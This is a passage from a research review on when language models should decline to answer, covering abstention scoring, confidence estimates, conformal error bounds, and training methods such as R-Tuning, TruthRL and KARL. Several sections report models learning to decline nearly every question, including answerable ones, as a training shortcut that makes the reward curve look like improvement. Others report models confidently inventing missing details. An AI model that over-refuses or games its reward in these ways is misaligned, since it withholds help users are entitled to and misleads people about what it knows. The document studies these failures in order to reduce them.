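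A decline rate above 90% leaves little room to rise, but four other models that declined 38% to 66% of the questions also barely reacted to the threshold. Moon also showed each of the 12 versions one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold. A model can therefore gain points under the proposed scoring by declining almost everything, so results from such a test should include whether the model's decisions change with the threshold.

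Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. The three categories of right, wrong and declined also don't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess", or distinguish small errors from dangerous ones.

### Estimating the chance of being right

The rule requires an estimate of $p$, and there are four common ways to get one.

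**Token probability** is the confidence measure that takes the least computation. It is either the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens or the probability of the first token alone. But a model may split its probability between several wordings of the same answer, which makes each look doubtful. Training a model to follow instructions can also distort the probabilities. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

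**The model's own judgement** is a score known as P(True). In a new conversation, the program shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct, offering two lettered options. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "correct".

**Stated confidence** is the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. In Moon's tests, nearly all of these percentages were close to the maximum, so they were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

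**Semantic entropy** measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. The program groups the answers by meaning and computes

$$SE = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If seven of ten answers name Canberra, in whatever wording, and three name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

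None of these scores is necessarily the probability that an answer is right. When Moon's models answered only if P(True) exceeded 0.75, they scored worse than if they had declined every question. Moon then used questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each P(True) level were right, and replaced each P(True) value with that share. The table compares applying a threshold to this converted score with using the prompt that includes the rule and the option to answer "I abstain".

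| Threshold | Prompt: answered | Prompt: right when answering | Converted P(True): answered | Converted P(True): right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the converted score, the models answered fewer questions as the threshold rose and were right more often. With the prompt, both figures barely changed. At 0.5, the models earned clearly more points with the converted score, mostly because they answered far more questions. At the higher thresholds, the two methods scored about the same. The conversion used other questions from the same test, so it faced an easier task than it would with new material.

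The models in Moon's tests were right on 35–61% of questions when they had to answer all of them, and on 82% of those where the converted P(True) exceeded 0.75. Their probabilities must therefore contain some information about which answers are right, although far from enough to catch every error. This contradicts the claim in Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) that a language model's probabilities reflect only how common a pattern is in text. Their paper, *Incentives or Ontology?*, objects to changing the benchmarks on the grounds that better scoring can't cure hallucination, because a model has no internal representation of what it knows and only an outside check can determine when it should decline.

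### Bounding errors with a calibration set

Conformal methods use a set of questions with known answers, called a calibration set, to choose a threshold that limits errors. They work with any confidence score, even one that isn't a true probability.

Suppose a developer wants a model to give wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. The developer has the model answer 99 calibration questions, records its confidence in each wrong answer, and sets the lowest threshold that at most nine of those confidence scores exceed. In use, the model answers only if its confidence is above the threshold.

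To see why this works, add one new question and rank all 100 by the model's confidence in its wrong answers, with correctly answered questions at the bottom. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places. The system gives a wrong answer only if the new question ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of at most 10%. In general, with $n$ calibration questions and a target error rate $\alpha$, the number of wrong answers above the threshold may be at most

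$$\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. A system meets a 10% limit if it answers half of the questions and gets 20% of those answers wrong, or if it declines every question.

### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so declining to give it withholds the true ones too. The same method can instead remove claims, starting with the least certain, until the rest are likely to be free of errors.

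The program splits each calibration answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. People or a checking program label every claim as true or false. For each answer, the program records the highest score among the answer's false claims, or 0 if there are none. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave no false claims in the answer.

Suppose nine calibration answers have scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the developer tolerates a false claim in 20% of answers. The formula allows $\lfloor 0.2 \times 10 \rfloor - 1 = 1$ answer above the threshold, so the threshold is the second-highest score, 0.7. If a new biography has claims scored at 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4, the developer removes the last one because it scores below 0.7. Over many such answers, at least 80% should contain no false claims after removal.

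An answer with no claims left counts as error-free, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that answers are useful. If models often give false claims high scores, the threshold must be high, which also removes most of the true claims. Removing a claim can also change the meaning of the next one, for example when the removed claim explained who "she" is.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **The new questions must resemble the calibration questions.** If users start asking about more obscure people, the error rate can exceed the limit.
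- **The model and the scoring method must stay the same.** After an update to the model, the developer has to calibrate again.
- **The labels must be right.** If the checker accepts false claims in the calibration answers, the threshold will be too low.

Even when all of these hold, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If 80% of questions are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones, error rates of 2.5% and 40%, respectively, satisfy a 10% limit. Someone who asks only about obscure people would get errors at four times that limit.

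Moon's converted P(True) score, which is not a conformal method and has no guarantee, worked poorly when the questions changed. Moon calibrated the score on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. When Moon calibrated the score on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the models declined more often than necessary.

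### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Mistral-7B named the wrong Welsh town 29 times out of 30, so two of its samples would agree on that town about 93% of the time. The semantic entropy of the 30 answers is only 0.15, and the maximum is 3.40. A question that the model answered correctly 29 times out of 30 would have the same entropy, so no threshold on semantic entropy can separate the two.

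Newer models also often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven sets of questions, with ten samples per question in most tests. In 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers, depending on the set, all samples were grouped as having the same meaning, giving a semantic entropy of zero.

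Some of these zeros may come from the grouping. The program grouped answers by comparing numerical representations of their meanings, which can be almost identical for answers that differ only in a name or a digit. On the set with the 99% figure, which consists of synthetic financial texts, standard semantic entropy did no better than chance at detecting GPT-5.4's errors, with an AUC of 0.49. A version that used degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.75, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, that version also did no better than chance.

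Token probabilities helped detect some of the errors that agreement between samples did not reveal. But in 21–56% of the cases where all samples had the same wrong meaning, token uncertainty was lower than for a typical right answer.

A model can make a confident error even when it has the fact. In HACK, Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again with different instructions. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when the instructions asked for truthful and accurate answers. With realistic instructions, the three models tested got about 4–11% of these questions wrong.

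Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the first token's probability, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, question set and measure, 9–43% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold.

Any imperfect threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side, so this alone doesn't show that confident errors are a separate kind. Comparing different sets of instructions gives better evidence. When Simhi and colleagues measured confidence by token probability on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two sets of instructions overlapped by 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for random samples of errors. The same questions therefore tend to produce confident errors under both sets of instructions. These models are small and date from 2024, but a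 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma was about as certain of its errors.

Methods that make a model decline when its certainty is low worked well on errors in general but caught far fewer of the errors the model made confidently. Probes lost less accuracy on these confident errors. A probe trained mostly on them did best, though it still missed many.

Conformal methods can't solve this problem. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong, and half of those errors have a semantic entropy of zero. Even the strictest threshold on semantic entropy then lets through wrong answers to 15% of all questions. To meet a 10% limit on wrong answers, the system would have to use a different signal or decline every question, including those it would have answered correctly.

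## Can models be trained to decline when they do not know?

A confidence threshold filters a model's answers without changing the model. A developer can also train the model itself to write "I don't know", or train an answer selector, a separate component that determines whether to show each answer. Either way, the training data must reflect which questions that particular model can answer correctly, because this varies between models.

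### R-Tuning

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to produce the right answer to every training question, including questions about facts it never stored. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, suspected that this teaches models to guess. The simplest version of their alternative has three steps:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. Wherever the model was wrong, a program replaces the right answer in the training data with a phrase such as "It is not known". The other answers stay as they are.
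3. The developer fine-tunes the model on this relabelled data.

After this training, a model replied "I do not know the answer" when asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. A model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "Music", though DuBridge was a physicist.

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in each training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. This wastes less training data and lets the developer decide later how much confidence to require for an answer.

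The table shows results for the relabelling version on the MMLU exam and on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions such as which country someone is a citizen of. All figures are per 100 questions, and the relabelling figures are calculated from the published answer rates and accuracies.

| Model and questions | Right, untrained | Right, ordinary fine-tuning | Right, relabelled | Wrong, relabelled | Declined, relabelled |
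|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | 37.8 | 63.7 | 37.9 | 6.2 | 55.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, new topics | 34.4 | 43.4 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 26.8 | 33.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 90.4 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 41.4 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |

In the first row, the relabelled model gave as many right answers as it did before training and far fewer wrong ones. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions produced about 26 more right answers per hundred than relabelling did. On new topics, the relabelled model also failed to give many of the right answers it could give before training.

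LLaMA-7B declined 90% of the MMLU questions. This is less damaging than it looks, because before it was trained to decline, the model answered only 26.8% correctly, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The larger model more clearly declined too often, since the proportion of all questions it answered correctly fell from 41.4% to 24.4%.

After training with the main version of R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined 95–99% of questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives in the wild, up from 2–17% before. However, these tests contain no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

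### Why relabelling makes models decline too much

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons a model may learn to decline questions it can answer. One is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. In the paper's example, the model correctly places O'Hare airport in Chicago but wrongly places Chicago Rockford airport there. The training data then pairs one airport question with "Chicago" and an almost identical one with "I don't know", and the model may learn to decline both.

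The other cause is that the model changes during fine-tuning while the labels stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the exam questions where that probability had been below 0.5. Relabelling would still teach the model to decline those questions.

Strict labelling also makes models decline questions they could answer. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. The more questions they labelled "I don't know", the more the model declined. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses reduced unnecessary declining, because the pairs also taught the model to prefer a right answer to an unneeded "I don't know".

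Zhu and colleagues tried to solve the problem by removing the conflicting examples. On MMLU, this lowered Llama 3 8B's wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6%, but also lowered its right answers from 63.9% to 53.3%. Right answers fell in seven of their eight comparisons with plain relabelling. The cleaner data made the models better at choosing which questions to answer, but mostly it made them decline more often.

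### TruthRL and its three-way reward

Relabelling settles which questions count as unknown before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning can score the model's responses throughout training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards within that group. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

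$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. A two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so both responses get −1. Both rewards equal the group's mean, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" gets 0 and the wrong answer gets −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for the wrong answer.

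If the group instead contains one "I don't know" and one right answer, the three-way rewards are 0 and 1, and declining has an advantage of −1. The three-way reward therefore encourages declining when the model's other attempts fail and discourages it when they succeed. Under the two-way reward, declining can score lower than another attempt but never higher, so the model stops declining.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, and for Qwen2.5 7B averaged across four question sets. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

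| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, with retrieved documents** | | | | |
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Relabelling | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| **Qwen, from memory** | | | | |
| No training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
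| Relabelling | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

With the three-way reward, Llama gave about 8 more right answers per hundred questions than before training, and less than half as many wrong ones. The comparison with the two-way reward is fairer because both models were trained with reinforcement learning. The three-way model gave about 4 fewer right answers per hundred than the two-way model and about 20 fewer wrong ones. If the two-way model had declined as many questions as the three-way model, but at random, it would have lost about 14 right answers and removed only 9 wrong ones.

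For Qwen, the three-way reward removed most wrong answers but also lowered accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%. Retrieved documents probably explain part of the difference, since training can improve how well a model uses a document but can't help it recall a fact it never stored. Results also differed by model. With documents, Qwen's average accuracy still fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.6%, while Llama's rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

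### Changing the reward for declining

In January 2026, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for declining and kept +1 for right and −1 for wrong answers. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. With a reward of $r$ for declining, answering is better only if

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth.

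| Reward for declining | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

When the reward for declining was −0.5, neither model declined, which makes sense because even a blind guess among four options would score as well on average. As the reward rose, Granite went from rarely declining to always declining within a narrow range. Always declining was probably not its best strategy at a reward of 0.3, where answering scores better than declining if more than 65% of the answers are right. At a reward of 0, about 71% of the answers Granite still gave were right.

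Qwen changed more gradually. Before training, and without the fifth option, it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% incorrectly. At 0.3, it answered 48.0% correctly and 10.3% incorrectly. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The method failed to teach Granite to decline maths problems without answer options. Granite declined only 0.03% of these before training, so there were almost no "I don't know" responses for the algorithm to reward. Training raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never declined.

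Jha and colleagues then added a fine-tuning step before reinforcement learning, using data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. They count this as a success because it halved the untrained model's errors. But the model declined more often than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone and was still less reliable when it answered, with a selective risk of 43% compared with 34%.

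### How training can end in declining everything

TruthRL can also make a model decline too often. Wei and colleagues used another language model as the grader in their main tests. When they used a simple rule-based program instead, the trained Llama model answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrongly and almost none correctly. A rule that compares wording can mark right answers as wrong, so training then favors declining over answering.

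In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the three-way reward again on Natural Questions, without documents. Qwen2.5 7B declined 83.0% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. They point out that early in training, groups with only wrong answers and "I don't know" far outnumber groups that contain both "I don't know" and a right answer. The model therefore learns to decline before it learns to answer. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal and learning stops.

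The KARL method penalises declining if any response in the group is right and rewards it if none is. At first, part of the training data uses an ordinary reward for right answers, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. The table also shows the score per 100 questions with 1 or 3 points deducted for each wrong answer.

| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
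|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL scores higher than the plain three-way reward if a wrong answer loses 1 point, but lower if it loses 3. About 60% of KARL's additional answers were right, so they are worthwhile only when the penalty for errors is small. *TIAR* (2026) describes another variant of TruthRL, which changes the advantages to teach models to decline unanswerable questions.

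Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that a simplified model can drift towards declining everything. It answers with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

and training adjusts $v$. The push from the reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The pull of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor and fades as well.

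The drift occurs if answering every question would lose points on average and the model's decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. Losing points on hard questions then makes the model decline easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, whose parameters affect both whether they answer and what they answer. But in an experiment, the penalty took no more than ten training steps to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model decline questions it could still solve.

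Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty chosen for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight responses are "I don't know", which earns 0, and one is an answer. If the answer is right and earns 1, its advantage is about +2.65. If it is wrong and loses 4.5, its advantage is about −2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 4.5 times as large. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, although with a penalty of 4.5 it should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 82%.

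One proposed solution is to have the model always answer and report its confidence. Training rewards right answers and accurate confidence reports, and the developer applies a confidence threshold for withholding answers only when the model is in use.

### Training the model compared with adding a selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B in October 2026. Their scoring rule gives $1-\tau$ points for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$, as it does under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

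They built the selector as follows:

1. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a program marked them right or wrong.
2. A fine-tuned copy of the model learned to predict these marks from the question and the answer.
3. Terven and colleagues used 500 other questions to convert the copy's scores into probabilities of being right.
4. For each test question, the program showed the original model's answer only if this probability exceeded $\tau$.

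The baseline was a filter that used the original model's own P(True) score, converted with the same 500 questions.

The reinforcement learning experiments covered four versions of the model, each trained three times. The versions differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the reward depended on the threshold in the prompt.

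The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, lowest-scoring version | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
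| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring version | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True) filter | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors on them. Almost all of the increase in coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers and the selector let through 20.9%. At 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the risk was 16.2% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter.

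The larger set of marked answers doesn't explain the gain by itself, because the results hardly changed when Terven and colleagues used the same marks only to readjust the P(True) score. The selector had learned to rank answers better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for P(True).

None of the changes to reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. Making the reward follow the threshold, for example, improved the score in two of three runs and lowered it in the third. All four versions did far better than the untrained model with the threshold in its prompt, so they learned to decline. But on TriviaQA, none scored higher on average than the P(True) filter, which doesn't require training the language model.

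The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours on one graphics processor, or about two hours each. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours, or less than 40 minutes each, plus time to prepare the answers. In use, the selector needs an extra pass to score every answer, while a model trained by reinforcement learning answers or declines in a single pass. For a service with many users, the extra passes could eventually take more computing time than the selector saved in training.

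**Transfer to new questions.** Both approaches scored below zero on NQ-Open, which is worse than declining every question. At a threshold of 0.65, the score turns negative when more than 35% of the answers given are wrong, and 45.7% of the selector's were. Some correct answers were marked wrong because the grading required an exact match with a listed answer. A review of 150 responses from both question sets found 40 such cases. With the reviewed marks, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than declining.

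Some trained models transfer better to new question sets. TruthRL trained Llama only on CRAG, but the model also gave fewer wrong answers on all three other question sets when it was given documents. On school maths problems, the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. The relabelled model declined 91.3% of the same problems, and the share it got right fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. If a selector transfers poorly, a developer can recalibrate it with a few hundred marked answers from the new source, without changing the language model. That would correct the selector's probabilities but not a poor ranking of the answers.

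**Response to a changed threshold.** Terven and colleagues also tested 200 TriviaQA questions at six thresholds. The table shows coverage, with selective risk in brackets.

| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring version | 29.8% (26.8%) | 30.3% (27.5%) | 26.5% (23.9%) | 24.5% (24.5%) |
| Selector | 45.7% (16.1%) | 33.5% (10.9%) | 10.3% (1.6%) | 1.3% (0%) |

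The trained model behaved almost the same at every threshold, while the selector became much stricter as the threshold rose. One reason is that the training algorithm compares rewards within a group of responses. A right answer earns 0.4 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.1 at a threshold of 0.9, while a wrong answer earns −0.6 and −0.9. The difference between right and wrong is 1 in both cases, so the model can't learn about the threshold from a group with no "I don't know" response.

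Cheng and colleagues trained a model so that developers could adjust how cautious it is without retraining it. They combined data relabelled at several levels of strictness and put the level in the prompt.

The weak results for reinforcement learning come from a small amount of training. Terven and colleagues had planned to use 1,008 questions but halved the number to save time, and each run made only 252 updates. The selector learned from all 2,000 questions and made 500 updates. Jha and colleagues trained on about 8,000 questions. The study therefore shows only that a selector gave better results with little computation, not that reinforcement learning is worse at teaching models to decline.

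A selector also can't correct an answer, whereas reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy on CRAG. The two methods could be combined. The two-way reward produced the most right answers in that test, and a selector could then remove some of the 39.5% that were wrong. But Terven and colleagues tested their selector only on the original model's answers, and the TruthRL comparisons don't include a selector.

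## How reliably do current models decline?

Researchers tested most of the training methods in the previous section on small open models, using questions that have an answer. People mostly use larger commercial models, and some of their questions have no definite answer. A model can go wrong by answering one of these questions or by declining a question it could have answered correctly.

### Questions without a definite answer

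*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some of the questions are answerable, but more than 35,000 should not get a definite answer. For each of the six kinds of these, the table gives an example and the share that Llama 3.1 8B declined, which is called abstention recall.

| Kind | Example | Declined by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent events | What is the current audience score of a new television season? | 95% |
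| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? | 82% |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Missing information | How much of a drug does a dog need at 5 mg per kilogram? | 69% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

Declining here includes asking for missing information, such as the dog's weight, and correcting a false premise, such as the claim that Orwell wrote the book. False premises are probably the hardest to handle because the model must have learned the correct fact and must also contradict the user.

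How often models declined questions with missing information depended heavily on the type of question. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything but the final question from some school maths problems, and Llama declined 91% of them. It declined only 53% of graduate-level science questions cut in the same way. On medical questions without the patient's details, some models declined almost none. The science and medical questions, unlike the maths problems, come with answer options, so a model may pick the one that looks best.

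Larger models were hardly better at declining. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had an average recall of 66%, 64% and 68%, respectively.

### What reasoning training changed

Two of the models were ordinary models given extra training to reason at length before answering. The table compares each with the model it came from.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
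|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (same model, trained to reason) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (same model, trained to reason) | 81% | 46% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which matches the average of these two drops in percentage points. In relative terms, the reasoning models declined to answer 39% and 30% less often.

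The models often invented the missing information. One maths problem had been cut to "How many bolts in total does it take?" s1.1 guessed that this was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. Doubt appeared more often in the written reasoning than in the final answers.

The set-up may have enlarged the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and then inserted a "Final Answer" heading, which encourages a definite answer. The average also comes from only two pairs of models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, although the two may differ in other ways.

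The grading is also uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The human check covered only responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models is unknown. The judge's instructions also included the label for whether the model should decline. If this biased the judge towards the label, the models would look better at declining than they were. The definition of abstention can matter even more than the judge. In Moon's tests of one model, a grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that required an explicit declaration counted 1%.

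A longer system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with little increase in unnecessary declining. The instructions were to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question unclear requests and false assumptions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt improves how models reason about uncertainty, but developers can easily use it.

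All 20 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. Reasoning training may or may not still have this effect.

### Newer reasoning models

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found a similar gap in September 2026 (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*). They compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from a set of school maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary number.

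This time nobody inserted a heading for the final answer, the models could write up to 10,000 tokens, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The reasoning models were still worse at declining than at answering, whereas the ordinary versions were better at declining, mainly in four of the six pairs. The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on anyway.

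The 83 human participants did better than every reasoning model, but their task was probably easier. They saw an example of each type of question and then pressed one of two buttons, "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", while a model had to point out the problem in its own words.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models to stop once they noticed a gap. Their reward is

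$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,A - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has $n$ sentences, and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is 0. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and rightly declines. If it continues to sentence 20 first, the reward is 1 − 0.5 × 15/20, or about 0.63. If it stops after sentence 6, the reward is 0.92.

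The table shows the 4-billion-parameter models' results on AbstentionBench questions. Both comparison rewards also count right decisions, but one adds a simple length penalty and the other doesn't depend on length.

| Reward used in training | Declined: subjective or false premise | Declined: other kinds | Right on answerable questions of other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46% | 69% | 72% |
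| Stop after noticing a gap | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Right decisions, length penalty | 73% | 84% | 64% |
| Right decisions only | 73% | 85% | 69% |

All three rewards narrowed the gap, but the one that ignored length raised recall more than the one for stopping early. On the school maths problems, the reward that ignored length also led to more right answers for all four models and higher recall for three of them, though for one of those three the difference was only 0.2 points. The better abstention therefore seems to come mostly from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding models for declining them, as in TruthRL, and not from shorter reasoning.

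The reward for stopping early also made the reasoning 44% shorter on average and kept the share of right answers on AbstentionBench steady. But the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the gains could be smaller on new material. Questions with false premises and subjective questions remained harder than the other kinds after every type of training.

### Current scores on obscure facts

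AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model recognises that something is wrong with a question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) has scores, as of 1 November 2026, for whether a model declines when a question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of the test. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models can't search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the two main measures are

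$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator, so it can differ widely from selective risk.

The published figures are enough to work out how often two of the leading models were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it gave about 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $x$ is its number of right answers per 100 questions, then

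$$x - 0.11\,(100 - x) = 54$$

which gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

| Per 100 questions (approximate) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% | 45 |

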